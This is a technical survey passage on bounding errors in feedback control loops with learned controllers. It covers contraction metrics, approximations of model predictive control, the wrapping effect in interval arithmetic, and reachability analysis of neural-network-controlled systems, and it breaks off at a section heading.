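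Learning errors often grow with the deviation. The tutorial's example is a learned state estimator, which multiplies a learned gain by the difference between the measured and predicted sensor readings. An error in the gain has no effect when the estimate is perfect, but its effect grows as the estimate gets worse. The learning error also grew with the deviation in the earlier example, where the reference loop was 0.9x and the learned loop was 2x + 0.01. The two loops differ by 0.01 + 1.1x for positive x, so ε₁ is 1.1. In discrete time ε₁ adds to L, which gives 0.9 + 1.1 = 2, the factor by which the learned loop actually expanded.

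Without contraction, the tutorial's bound grows exponentially with time, even if ε₁ is zero.

### Loops that contract only in a region

Many loops contract near the intended motion but not elsewhere, often because the actuator has a limited range. Suppose the plant xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ again has the controller uₜ = −0.5xₜ, but the command cannot go beyond 1 in either direction. While x lies between −2 and 2, the loop shrinks every difference by 30% a step. Outside that interval the command stays at its limit and no longer responds to the state, so differences grow by 20% a step, as they would in the plant alone. Two runs at 3 and 4 move to 2.6 and 3.8, which widens the gap between them from 1 to 1.2. Both still converge to zero, but a run that starts above 5 never does.

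A loop with several stable outcomes cannot contract on a region that contains two of them, because runs that have settled at different outcomes stay apart. The loop xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.1(xₜ − xₜ³) can settle at 1 or at −1. Between 0.7 and 1.3 its factor L is at most 0.953, so the formula gives an error ceiling of about 21ε, or 0.85 for ε = 0.04. But between 0 and 1 the loop moves the state towards 1 by at most 0.0385 a step. If the learned controller pushes the state down by 0.04 at every step, the state drifts past zero within a few hundred steps and settles near −1.16, more than 2 away from a reference run resting at 1. The ceiling does not apply to this run because the state left the interval in which L = 0.953 was correct.

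To rule this out, the engineer needs an *invariant set*, a set of states that the loop cannot leave while the errors stay within a stated limit. One step of this loop takes 0.7 to 0.736, 1.3 to 1.21, and every state in between to a value between 0.736 and 1.21. The interval from 0.7 to 1.3 is therefore invariant for errors of up to 0.035 a step. The ceiling of 0.21 for ε = 0.01 is valid if both runs start in this interval.

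With more state variables, engineers usually describe an invariant set with a *Lyapunov function*, a function V of the state that falls at every step, much as energy falls in a system with friction. If V falls at every state where it is below some level c, a run that starts below c stays below it. For a moving target, the error bound defines a *tube*, the set of states within that bound of the target at each moment. The engineer has to check that both the contraction condition and the limit on the learning error hold throughout the tube. Otherwise, the bound rests on the circular argument described in the first section.

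Physical contact causes a different problem. Two almost identical runs of a walking robot put a foot down at slightly different moments. Between those moments, one foot has stopped while the other is still falling, so their velocities differ by the full speed of impact, however close the runs were. Switching can have the same effect, for instance if a controller steers left or right around an obstacle depending on a tiny difference in position. The curve between two states then breaks into separate pieces, and the argument about its length no longer works. The basic matrix condition does not cover systems that combine smooth motion with jumps, but researchers have extended contraction theory to include them.

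### Finding and checking a metric

Tsukamoto and colleagues note that the inertia matrix is an easy choice of metric for many mechanical systems. Most nonlinear loops have no such easy choice, and the engineer has to search for a metric numerically. With a fixed contraction rate, the matrix condition is linear in the metric M, so finding an M that satisfies it at a finite number of states is a semidefinite program, the same kind of problem that LipSDP solves for networks.

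However, the condition has to hold at each of the infinitely many states in the region. If the equations of motion are polynomials, *sum-of-squares* methods can cover all the states at once, but the size of the problem grows exponentially with the number of variables. A *neural contraction metric* avoids this growth by computing good metrics at many sampled states and training a network to reproduce them. The network immediately supplies a metric for any state, but nobody has checked the condition between the samples. The tutorial treats the network's inaccuracy as another learning error, which the engineer also has to bound.

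*Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) checks the condition over a whole region. It compares two nearby states directly instead of using the Jacobian, because a loop with a ReLU controller has kinks where the Jacobian does not exist. For every state x in the region and every small displacement δ, the loop is run for one step from x and from x + δ. The weighted length of the difference between the two resulting states must be at most a fixed fraction of the weighted length of δ. The theorem requires the step to be continuous, so it allows kinks but not jumps.

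Their method first finds a Lyapunov function and an invariant set. It then trains a metric of the form M(x) = μI + R(x)ᵀR(x), where μ is a positive number, I is the identity matrix and R is a neural network. This form guarantees that every displacement has a positive length. During training, a gradient search looks for pairs of states that violate the condition and adds them to the training data. Finally, the program α,β-CROWN tries to prove the condition everywhere. It computes a guaranteed lower bound on an expression over a box of inputs. If the bound is too weak, it splits the box and repeats the computation on the smaller boxes.

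The researchers tested the method on four systems and compared it with the best-known simple alternative, a constant metric taken from a quadratic Lyapunov function. The percentages are the shares of the invariant set on which the researchers could certify contraction.

| System | Neural metric | Constant metric | Time to verify neural metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 33.7% | 109 seconds |
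| Polynomial system | 92.8% | 13.8% | 290 seconds |
| Two-machine power system | 100% | 31.3% | 62 seconds |
| Pendulum with a neural-network controller | 88.6% | none | 5.8 hours |

The pendulum was the first loop with a neural-network controller to have a certified region of contraction. Because the certificate covers the learned loop itself, an engineer could use the form of the recursion that needs ε to hold only along the reference run. This avoids the hardest measurement, provided the reference run also stays in the certified region.

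All four systems have only two state variables, though, compared with six in the cruise-control problem. The verifier searches over pairs of states, so each extra state variable adds two dimensions to the search. The jump from minutes to hours for the pendulum suggests that a network in the loop also adds a lot of computation. Li and colleagues report the size of the certified regions but not the contraction rates or condition numbers, which an error budget needs. They advise against training the metric too strongly towards a low condition number, since that makes a valid metric harder to find. The certificates prove that errors shrink, but the ceiling on the error could still be too high to be useful. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using the same verifier for control.

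### Fixing the budget before training

An engineer can also choose the permitted error first, design a trusted controller that tolerates it, and then train a network to stay within it. The trusted controller is usually a *model predictive controller* (MPC). At every step, it solves an optimisation problem to plan a sequence of commands, applies only the first, and plans again from the new state. Engineers replace the MPC with a network because solving the problem can take too long for a fast machine or a cheap processor.

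In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) worked this out for a simulated chemical reactor. The reactor's state is a temperature and a concentration, and the controller sets the coolant flow on a scale from 0 to 2. They required the controller to keep the reactor within its limits even if every command was wrong by up to 0.0051, about 0.25% of the scale.

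The controller plans with limits stricter than the real ones. The further ahead it plans, the further the real state may be from the plan, so the limits tighten along the plan. The amount of tightening depends on contraction. Near any planned run, a feedback law can multiply a suitable weighted distance between the real and planned states by about 0.9956 each step. Over the plan's 180 steps, this keeps the tightening to about 27% of the permitted range, compared with 40% if errors neither shrank nor grew. If errors grew by 5% a step, the tightening would use up the whole range after 65 steps.

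Hertneck and colleagues also calculated that an older design, based on Lipschitz constants, would have permitted an error of only 10⁻⁴¹, presumably because it compounds a constant above 1 over the whole plan. Both designs are valid for the same reactor, but only the one that uses contraction permits an error that training can achieve.

The controller plans again from the actual state at every step, so errors at earlier steps do not reduce the error allowed at later ones. As long as every command stays within 0.0051 of the MPC's, the set of states from which the MPC can find a plan is invariant, so the state never leaves it, however many steps the controller runs.

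The researchers still had to show that the network stays within the tolerance. They computed the MPC's command at 1.6 million states and used these to train a network with hidden layers of 2, 50 and 50 neurons. Then they ran the learned loop from 34,980 random starting states and compared the two controllers at every step, until the state was close enough to the target for a simple controller to take over. In 99.87% of the runs, every command was within the tolerance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent samples, we can be 99% confident that this share is within 0.87 percentage points of the true one, and so that at least 99% of starting states lead to a run that stays within the tolerance.

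The test measures the error at the states the learned loop visits, which is where the recursion requires a bound. But it bounds only the probability that the error exceeds the tolerance, so up to 1% of starting states may lead to a run that does. Such a run is not necessarily unsafe, but the proof doesn't cover it. The stated confidence is also slightly too high if the researchers had to repeat the test, because their procedure adds runs until the test succeeds, while the inequality assumes a number of runs fixed in advance. The whole process took about 500 hours on a four-core PC. The finished network computes a command in 3 milliseconds, over 200 times faster than the MPC.

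Later work has tried to replace the statistical test with a bound that covers every state. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, use the distance r from a state to the nearest training point. Moving from that state to the training point changes the MPC's command by at most its Lipschitz constant times r, and likewise for the network. The error at any state is therefore at most

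(largest error at a training point) + (L_MPC + L_NN)·r.

If the training points are dense enough, the error is within the tolerance across the whole region. The 2023 paper *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees* reaches a similar goal with kernel interpolation instead of a neural network. Kernel interpolation fits a smooth function through data points.

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, applied the bound to a reactor whose state is four concentrations. They allowed an error of 0.05 in the command, a tenth of its range. The two Lipschitz constants were about 3.2 and 3.5, so every state had to lie within 0.006 of a training point, which required 6,417,883 points. The largest error in 16,000 evaluations along simulated runs was 0.00086, about a 58th of the error allowed.

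Nearly all of the certified error comes from the gaps between training points. The network's error at the points was at most 0.0014, and the term for the gaps adds 0.04. To certify an error of 0.005, the points would have to be 11 times closer together in each of four dimensions, which would take roughly 95 billion points. The number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables, whereas the number of test runs that Hertneck and colleagues needed does not depend on how many state variables there are.

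The guarantee also rests on two assumptions that Alsmeier and colleagues did not prove. First, they estimated the MPC's Lipschitz constant from its slope at 10,000 states, but the slope may be steeper between those states. Second, an MPC's response can change abruptly where a different limit becomes active, so the theorem requires the nearby training point to lie on the same side of any such change. A dense grid makes this likely but does not ensure it.

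Their MPC doesn't use the contracting feedback law that Hertneck and colleagues used, and the paper's supplement works out the effect for a small drone moving vertically. In the analysis, the drone's position and speed errors grow by up to 5% a step. With a permitted thrust error of 3 newtons and a 30-step plan, the planner has to give up 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the speed range. Holding the full thrust error for 29 steps would shift a drone of that mass by about 3 metres and change its speed by 4.4 metres per second, while the analysis allows for 9.4 metres and 9.4 metres per second. The researchers suggest adding a feedback law to keep the tube narrow, but they note that this helps only if someone can prove that the errors then contract.

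## Why can a computed bound grow when the true set of states does not?

A computed bound can grow exponentially even when the control loop shrinks every error. This happens because the computation refits the enclosure at every step, so each step starts from everything inside the last enclosure, including states that no run can reach.

### A square that turns

The simplest shape is an upright box, which gives each state variable a lowest and a highest value. *Interval arithmetic* computes with such ranges instead of single numbers. For example, [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7], and [3, 5] − [1, 2] = [1, 4], since the smallest difference is 3 − 2 and the largest is 5 − 1. Programs round the lower end down and the upper end up, so rounding errors don't make the result invalid.

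Suppose two state variables, x and y, each lie between −1 and 1, so that the possible states fill a square. Each step of the loop turns the plane by 45 degrees:

x′ = (x − y)/√2 and y′ = (x + y)/√2.

After one step, the true set is a square standing on one corner. Interval arithmetic gives x′ and y′ the range from −√2 to √2, which is exact for each variable on its own. But the upright box with these sides has twice the area of the tilted square. The next step rotates the whole box, and the new box around it runs from −2 to 2 in each variable, although the true set is the original square again. This growth, called the *wrapping effect*, widens the box by a factor of √2 at every step, so after 20 steps it is 1,024 times as wide as the square.

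Now let each step also shrink the plane by a fixed factor. The table gives half the width of the true set and of the box after 50 steps.

| Factor per step | True set | Box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (rotation only) | 1 | 33.6 million |
| 0.8 | 0.000014 | 479 |
| 0.7 | 0.000000018 | 0.60 |

With a factor of 0.8, the true set shrinks to almost nothing while the box grows by about 13% a step. With a factor of 0.7, the box shrinks by only 1% a step and can still be very loose. If each step adds an error of up to 0.01 to each variable, the box levels off at a half-width of about 1.0, although the true errors never exceed 0.04.

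The loop with factor 0.8 contracts in ordinary distance, so the recursion eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·eₜ + ε gives an error ceiling of 5ε. Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, explains why a box gives a much looser bound. An upright square is a "ball" when the distance between two states is the larger of their coordinate differences. One step of this loop can stretch that distance by a factor of 1.13. The box bound therefore compounds the worst stretch of each step, as the product of norms did for the drifting spacecraft, and ignores the combined effect of the steps.

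### A test for linear loops

For a linear loop xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ, the widths of the box follow wₜ₊₁ = |A|wₜ, where |A| is A with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The *spectral radius* ρ of a matrix is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, and it gives the long-run growth factor per step. If ρ(A) < 1, the loop is stable and the true set shrinks to a point, but the box generally still grows without limit if ρ(|A|) > 1.

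*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2023) gives an example from signal processing. A filter computes each output as 1.8 times the last output minus 0.9 times the one before that, plus an input term that varies by half a percent either way. Its output settles near 14. Here ρ(A) is 0.949, but ρ(|A|) is 2.208 because the widths add up as 1.8 times the last width plus 0.9 times the one before that. The computed range is about 6,000 wide after 15 steps and 4 × 10¹⁷⁰ wide after 500.

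Boxes work well when A has no negative entries, because |A| then equals A. This is true of the previous section's example, p′ = 0.5p + v and v′ = 0.5v. With errors of up to 0.01 in each variable, the box bounds are 0.06 for p and 0.02 for v, whereas the recursion in ordinary distance gave a bound of 590 after 50 steps.

*Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) gives ρ(|A|) = cos α + sin α for a rotation by an angle α of up to 90 degrees. A full turn in eight steps of 45 degrees therefore widens the box by a factor of 16, while the same turn in 360 steps of one degree widens it by a factor of about 480. Using smaller time steps to model the plant more accurately may thus make the bound much looser.

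### How general the effect is

Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov write in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (2005) that Ramon Moore, who developed interval methods in the 1960s, observed the effect in 1965. He was computing guaranteed solutions of differential equations, and his standard example was also a rotating box. Kühn writes that interval methods then acquired a "stigma of exponential overestimation" for problems that run over time.

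For decades, researchers discussed wrapping mainly in connection with differential equations. Lohner (2001), in *On the Ubiquity of the Wrapping Effect*, argued that it is much more widespread. By Revol's summary, it can occur wherever a program repeatedly multiplies a range by a matrix and adds something, such as when solving triangular systems of equations or computing derivatives automatically. In the same book, Nedialkov and Jackson, in *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*, treated wrapping as an instability of the numerical method to study it through eigenvalues instead of geometry.

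Rump (1999), in *Verified Solution of Large Linear and Nonlinear Systems*, shows the same kind of growth in Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations. He ran it in interval arithmetic on random matrices whose entries were known exactly, so the only errors came from rounding. The uncertainty in the last entry was about 10⁻¹³ for 10 equations and 0.03 for 50, and the computation broke down at 60. The equations were not especially sensitive to errors, and Rump attributes the growth to the number of operations.

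### Variables that appear twice

Interval arithmetic can also overstate a range within a single formula. If x lies between −1 and 1, it gives x − x the range [−2, 2], because it treats the two appearances of x as unrelated variables. This is called the *dependency problem*. In the earlier loop xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − 0.5xₜ, it has the same effect as adding sensitivities, giving a factor of 1.7 per step instead of 0.7.

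Rewriting the formula sometimes removes the problem. Neher and colleagues use the example x/(1 + x) for x between 1 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives [1/3, 1], although the true range is [1/2, 2/3]. If we rewrite the function as 1 − 1/(1 + x), x appears only once and interval arithmetic gives the exact range.

Rewriting the formulas doesn't help with the turning square, where x and y appear only once in each formula. The error arises because the box loses the relation between the variables. On the tilted square, x′ can reach √2 only when y′ is 0, but the box allows both to be √2 at once. At the next step, x″ = (x′ − y′)/√2. Substituting the starting values cancels the x terms and leaves x″ = −y. Interval arithmetic cannot make this cancellation, because the box stores only a separate range for each of x′ and y′. For this reason Neumaier counts wrapping as a special form of dependence, while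 Neher and colleagues list it as a separate source of error. To reduce wrapping, a program has to store more than a range for each variable, or enclose the set in a box less often.

### Wrapping less often

When the loop is linear and the matrix A is constant, a program can combine several steps and fit a box only once, after the last one. Two steps of the loop with factor 0.8 rotate the set by 90 degrees and scale it by 0.64. Rotating an upright square by 90 degrees maps it onto itself, so the box is exact.

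Revol searched for a step count k with ρ(|Aᵏ|) below 1 and computed only every k-th state. In tests with 10 and 100 variables, the interval widths stayed bounded and the method took less time than ordinary interval arithmetic. In a paper on intersections of zonotopes, Althoff and Krogh note that the reachable sets of linear systems with a fixed matrix can always be computed without wrapping. A loop with a neural network has no fixed matrix, so these methods do not apply to it directly.

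### Coordinates that turn with the set

A program can also tilt the box into a *parallelepiped*, a box with slanted sides. It stores a centre, a matrix whose columns give the directions of the edges, and a range along each edge. If it multiplies the edges by A at every step, the shape follows a linear loop exactly and only the newly added errors need wrapping.

This fails when the loop shrinks some directions much faster than others. The edges gradually line up and the shape becomes a sliver, so its ends have to extend a long way to fit even a small error inside.

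Rudolf Lohner's method, from his 1988 dissertation, keeps the edges perpendicular. It uses the *QR factorisation*, which writes a matrix as a product of Q, whose columns are perpendicular and of length one, and R, which has only zeros below its diagonal. If Qₜ holds the present directions, each step does the following:

1. Multiply the directions by A, and sort the resulting edges so that the longest comes first.
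2. Factorise the result into Qₜ₊₁ and R, and take Qₜ₊₁ as the new directions.
3. Multiply the widths by |R|, then add the new error, measured along the new directions.

In the loop with factor 0.8, A times the upright directions is 0.8 times a rotation by 45 degrees. The factorisation puts the rotation into Q and leaves R as 0.8 times the identity matrix, so each step multiplies the widths by exactly 0.8. After 20 steps the tilted box has a half-width of 0.0115, the same as the true set, while the upright box would have reached 11.8. With an added error of up to 0.01 per variable at each step, the tilted box's half-width settles at about 0.06, which is also the true extent of the set along those axes.

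Neher and colleagues tested all three shapes on linear differential equations with three variables, starting from ranges 0.002 wide. They aimed to reach time 100.

| Shape | Contraction | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright box | reached 100 | stopped at 76.5 | stopped at 85.5 |
| Parallelepiped | stopped at 52.6 | reached 100 | stopped at 75.2 |
| Lohner's tilted box | reached 100 | reached 100 | reached 100 |

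In the case with both contraction and rotation, Lohner's method gave a final range for the first variable that was 0.0027 wide.

The method stores one matrix and one box. Its computation per step grows with the cube of the number of variables, compared with the square for upright boxes, but Revol measured only about twice the running time for ten variables.

Lohner's method does not remove all wrapping. Kühn constructed six steps in the plane that slant the set, undo the slant, stretch the set to double length, slant it in the other direction, undo that slant, and undo the stretch. The true set returns to its original shape every six steps, but Lohner's rectangle doubles in size. After 1,000 steps, the rectangle is 10⁵⁰ times too large. The method also diverged in Revol's tests with 10 and 100 variables. This is surprising because she quotes a bound by Nedialkov and Jackson that stays finite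 for the kind of matrices she tested. Her implementation of the rotations may explain the difference.

### Ellipsoids

An ellipsoid is a ball that a matrix has stretched and turned, so the program stores it as a centre and one matrix. A linear step maps an ellipsoid exactly onto another ellipsoid, so rotation does not make the computed bound grow. Under the 0.8 loop, a disc's radius is multiplied by 0.8 at each step. The error bounds of contraction theory also describe ellipsoids when the metric is constant.

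An ellipsoid also loses accuracy when the starting set is a box, because it has to go around the corners. For a cube with six variables, the surrounding ball reaches 2.4 times as far along each axis as the cube does. Adding an error set to an ellipsoid loses accuracy too, because the result is generally not an ellipsoid and the program has to fit a new one around it at every step. In the 0.8 loop with errors of up to 0.01 per variable, the simplest fit gives a disc whose radius levels off at 0.071, compared with a true extent of about 0.06. The loss is small for this loop, but Kühn describes constructing good ellipsoids in general as hard.

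### Zonotopes

Kühn's remedy was the *zonotope*, a set defined by a centre c and a list of vectors called generators. It contains every point c + s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …, where each coefficient s ranges from −1 to 1. The original square has the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Zonotopes handle both operations of a linear loop exactly. The program applies A by multiplying each generator by A, and adds an error box by appending the box's generators to the list. In the 0.8 loop, the square's two generators turn and shrink, and each step's error adds two more.

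The list of generators therefore gets longer at every step. With six state variables, it reaches 306 generators after 50 steps, which a computer can easily handle. But the total work grows with the square of the number of steps, so over many thousands of steps, programs shorten the list by replacing some generators with a box that contains everything they span. This replacement causes wrapping again, but only in part of the set.

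The bound's growth depends heavily on which generators are boxed. If a method keeps two groups and always boxes the smaller one, both groups get boxed about every second step, and Kühn notes that the growth is exponential again. His *cascade reduction* instead boxes a small group of recent errors repeatedly and leaves the large group alone until the small group has outgrown it. It then boxes both together and starts a new small group.

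With m groups, Kühn proved that the excess grows no faster than exp(c·n^(1/m)) after n steps, where c is a constant. With ten groups, going from one step to a thousand only doubles the exponent. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and that no stretch of consecutive steps amplifies errors by more than a fixed factor. Kühn did not know whether the bound holds with rounding. On the six-step sequence on which Lohner's method failed, ten groups gave no visible excess in 1,000 steps. Work and storage grow in proportion to m, which Kühn typically set between 3 and 15.

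*Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* describes a newer approach that shortens the list automatically while limiting how far the reduced set can extend beyond the original.

*Affine arithmetic* uses the same representation for ordinary calculations. Each quantity is a number plus a sum of shared error terms, so x − x is exactly zero (Rump and Kashiwagi, *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*). This reduces both the dependency problem and wrapping. Multiplication is less accurate because the program has to bound products of error terms with a new, independent term. If x lies between 1 and 3, the usual formula gives x² the range [−1, 9], which contains zero, so a later division by x² fails. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives [1, 9], so Rump and Kashiwagi compute both ranges and use whichever is better. In Revol's tests with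 ten variables, affine arithmetic kept the widths bounded but took roughly 900 times as long as boxes. With 100 variables, the widths still exploded, but later.

### Taylor models

When the loop is nonlinear, the true set may curve, and any flat-sided shape that contains it must also cover the empty space inside the bend. A *Taylor model*, which Martin Berz and his colleagues developed from the 1990s on, can follow the curve. It stores a polynomial in the starting values plus a remainder interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

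Neher and colleagues work through the equations u′ = v and v′ = u², where the prime now denotes a rate of change. The variables start at u = 1 + a and v = −1 + b, where a and b each lie between −0.05 and 0.05. After 0.1 time units, the model for v is −0.909 + 0.19a + 1.01b + 0.1a², with a remainder of less than 0.0002 in size. The a² term describes the bend. On this problem, Lohner's program AWA had to stop at time 3.75, while the Taylor model program COSY Infinity continued to time 6.

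A Taylor model's polynomial keeps the relations between the variables, but its remainder is an upright box, so it is subject to the wrapping effect like any other box. Neumaier therefore rejected an early claim that Taylor models practically eliminate the effect. In the 0.8 loop, the polynomial part is exact. But if a learned controller adds an error of up to 0.01 to each variable at every step, that error goes into the remainder, because the error is not a known function of the starting values. After 50 steps the remainder has a half-width of 36, although the true error stays below 0.06.

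So Taylor models need one of the earlier remedies for their remainders. *Shrink wrapping* enlarges the polynomial part slightly to absorb the remainder. For linear loops, this works like the parallelepiped method and fails in the same cases. In the test that combined contraction and rotation, Neher and colleagues got final ranges of about ±10⁴⁴ without a remedy and ±10¹⁰⁷ with shrink wrapping, and only the version with Lohner's QR step succeeded.

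The amount of computation also rises quickly with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomial. Each polynomial has up to 190 coefficients with two variables and degree 18, the setting in the comparison with AWA, and would have up to 134,596 with six variables at the same degree. The extra accuracy can justify the added computation when the starting ranges are small and the equations are strongly nonlinear. Neumaier reports calculations of an asteroid's orbit in which a tuned Taylor model program overestimated the range about 1,000 times less per revolution than AWA, but took about 60 times as long.

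### Splitting the starting set

A program can also cut the starting set into smaller pieces and follow each one separately. This works well against errors from nonlinearity. Neumaier notes that, for the better methods of bounding a formula, the excess width is proportional to the square of the input width once the boxes are small enough. Halving the width of the boxes then cuts the excess to a quarter.

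Splitting helps much less against wrapping. If we cut the turning square into four smaller squares, each starts at half the width, but its width still grows by a factor of √2 each step. The smaller boxes reach any given size only two steps later, and tracking them takes four times the computation. Keeping every box no larger than the original square for 20 steps would take about a million pieces. Splitting the starting set also doesn't reduce errors that enter later, such as those of a learned controller.

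In a linear loop, following only the corners of the starting box avoids wrapping, because the image of the box lies between the images of its corners. Revol did this for the filter, with the input fixed at either end of its range, and got an output range whose width was about 1% of the output. That took four runs, but six variables would take 4,096. Runs with a constant input also do not cover an input that changes from step to step.

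## How tight are the bounds computed for neural-network control loops?

To bound a loop that contains a neural network, a program has to carry a set of states repeatedly through the plant's equations and the network. Researchers had good methods for each part before they had any for the whole loop, and much of the looseness in a computed bound comes from how a tool joins the two parts.

### Two programs connected end to end

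The simplest tools alternate between two existing programs. A network verifier takes the current enclosure and returns a set containing every command the network could give. A plant program then takes the enclosure and that set and returns the next enclosure. In *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021) explain that the result is correct but often too loose to use, because the two programs represent sets differently and each conversion discards relations between variables.

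This arrangement also separates each command from the state that produced it, so it loses the controller's stabilizing effect, just as adding sensitivities does. Suppose the plant is again x′ = 1.2x + u, and the network's command is always within 0.1 of −0.5x. If x is between −1 and 1, the verifier correctly returns a command range of −0.6 to 0.6. The plant program then has to include the state 1 with the command 0.6, so it returns a range of −1.8 to 1.8, although the true next state is between −0.8 and 0.8. After 20 steps, the computed range is about ±46,000, while the true range is ±0.33.

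*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) explains that the verifier also becomes less accurate as its set of inputs grows. Many verifiers replace each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. At zero, the best upper line is 0.5 too high if the ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, and 5 too high if it lies between −10 and 10.

Schilling and colleagues show the effect with a network that steers a unicycle to a small target in 50 steps. The tool NNV, which treated the plant program as a black box, lost precision quickly and ran out of memory before it finished.

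### Keeping the command tied to the state

One remedy is to describe the network's output as a function of the state instead of as a range. The verifier CROWN computes two linear functions that enclose the network on a given box of states:

C₁x + d₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ C₂x + d₂.

In the example, the linear bounds could be −0.5x − 0.1 and −0.5x + 0.1. Substituting them into the plant's equation puts the next state between 0.7x − 0.1 and 0.7x + 0.1. For x between −1 and 1, this gives the correct range, −0.8 to 0.8. The tool CROWN-Reach inserts linear bounds of this kind into Taylor models of the plant.

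Straight lines fit a ReLU badly near its kink. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, use curves instead. A *polynomial zonotope* is a zonotope that may also multiply its generators by powers and products of the coefficients, as in this set from their paper:

(4, 4) + (2, 0)α₁ + (1, 2)α₂ + (2, 2)α₁³α₂ + (1, 0)β₁.

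The α coefficients can appear in several terms, so they record how the variables depend on one another. Each β appears only once and can represent an unexplained error. Layer by layer, the program replaces each neuron's activation function with a quadratic and adds an interval for the replacement error. The resulting commands are polynomials in the same α coefficients as the states, plus error terms, so the plant analysis can match each command to the states that produced it.

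For a ReLU with inputs between −1 and 1, the quadratic (x + 1)²/4 is never below the ReLU and at most 0.25 above it, so it gives a band 0.25 wide. Two parallel lines need a band 0.5 wide. The quadratic loses this advantage when the input range is lopsided. For inputs between −1 and 9, the same construction needs a band about 1.9 wide, compared with 0.9 for straight lines. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore suggest computing several approximations and keeping the one with the smallest error. The polynomials also get longer at every layer, so the program has to shorten them from time to time.

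JuliaReach, the tool that Schilling and colleagues work on, uses Taylor models for the plant and ordinary zonotopes for the network. Its conversion from one to the other keeps the linear part exactly and boxes only the rest. For example, if a and b lie between −1 and 1, then 0.6a² lies between 0 and 0.6, so

1.7 − 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.6a² becomes 2.0 − 0.5a + 0.4b ± 0.3.

The network verifier uses this simplified set to bound the commands. The plant program then continues from the original Taylor model of the states, which preserves the relations among the state variables from step to step. But the commands appear to enter the plant's equations with new variables. If so, this method still loses the link between state and command and has to compensate in other ways, such as splitting the starting set.

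### One step at a time or many steps at once

Most tools simplify the reachable set after every step and start the next step from the result. One can instead write several steps of the loop as one long network and bound its output directly, much as one can multiply out several steps of a linear loop before fitting a box. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, call the first method recursive and the second one-shot.

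Chen and colleagues found that the one-shot method does not always give tighter bounds than the recursive method, even though it takes more computation and never replaces an intermediate state with a box. They trained a network to imitate an oscillator with two state variables, and bounded its states with two versions of linear bound propagation. The one-shot boxes were tighter with the backward version, which starts at the output and substitutes the bounds of one layer after another until it reaches the initial state. Within two steps, they were looser than the recursive boxes with the forward version, which starts at the initial state and pushes linear bounds through the layers in order.

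They then proved that the one-shot bound is at least as tight as the recursive one for a large class of verifiers. These verifiers find the smallest and largest possible outputs by solving an optimisation problem, directly or in effect, in which each layer has its own constraints and shares no auxiliary variables with other layers. The recursive method solves a relaxed version of this problem, because it lets the intermediate state be any point in a box. Every point that satisfies the one-shot constraints therefore also satisfies the recursive ones. The recursive minimum is then no higher and the maximum no lower, so the resulting set is at least as large.

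The class includes exact verifiers for ReLU networks, verifiers based on linear programming, and backward linear bounds. Chen and colleagues could not write forward linear bounds as a problem of this kind.

The one-shot method can give much tighter bounds than the recursive method. In one test, a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons imitated the complete loop of a cart balancing a pole, at 20 steps a second. With linear programming, the recursive boxes became far too large within eight steps, while the one-shot boxes stayed informative for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds. But computing eight steps took 161 seconds with the one-shot method and 3.1 seconds with the recursive one. Another test, on a more detailed model with disturbances, used backward bounds, which take less computation, and both methods became too loose after three steps. All these bounds apply to networks that imitate the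 cart and pole, so a guarantee for the physical machine would also have to include the imitation error.

Chen and colleagues recommend combining as many steps as time and memory allow. An engineer can also keep the recursive method and use a shape with more sides. In the oscillator example, going from four sides to eight narrowed the gap between the two methods. However, good directions for the extra sides are hard to find when there are many state variables.

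### What determines the width of a box

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove a limit on how loose a box can become. Let r(t) be the largest distance, in any coordinate, between a true run and the edges of the computed box at time t. Then

r(t) ≤ eᶜᵗ·r(0) + ((eᶜᵗ − 1)/c)·(ℓη + mω).

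Here η is the verifier's error, the largest distance between the network's true command at a state and the verifier's bounds on it. The disturbance term ω is the largest distance between the actual disturbance and the limits assumed for it. The numbers ℓ and m are the plant's sensitivities to the command and to the disturbance, and c is an expansion rate.

The formula is the continuous-time counterpart of the recursion eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·eₜ + ε. The width of the box depends on the expansion rate, the initial width, the verifier's error and any disturbance. For example, with r(0) = 0.1, η = 0.01, ℓ = 1 and no disturbance, the bound after five seconds is 1.44 if c is 0.5 per second, and 1.22 of that comes from the initial width. If c is −0.5 per second, the bound is 0.027, and most of it comes from the verifier's error.

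The rate c describes the box computation, and the boxes may expand even when the loop contracts, as they did for the turning square. Harapanahalli and colleagues also give an easier estimate of c, which adds the plant's own rate to ℓ times a Lipschitz constant for the network's bounds. Like any sum of sensitivities, this estimate can't show that a controller stabilises an unstable plant. The proof assumes that the network updates its command continuously, but the loops in their experiments hold each command until the next control step.

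### Splitting boxes only where they grow

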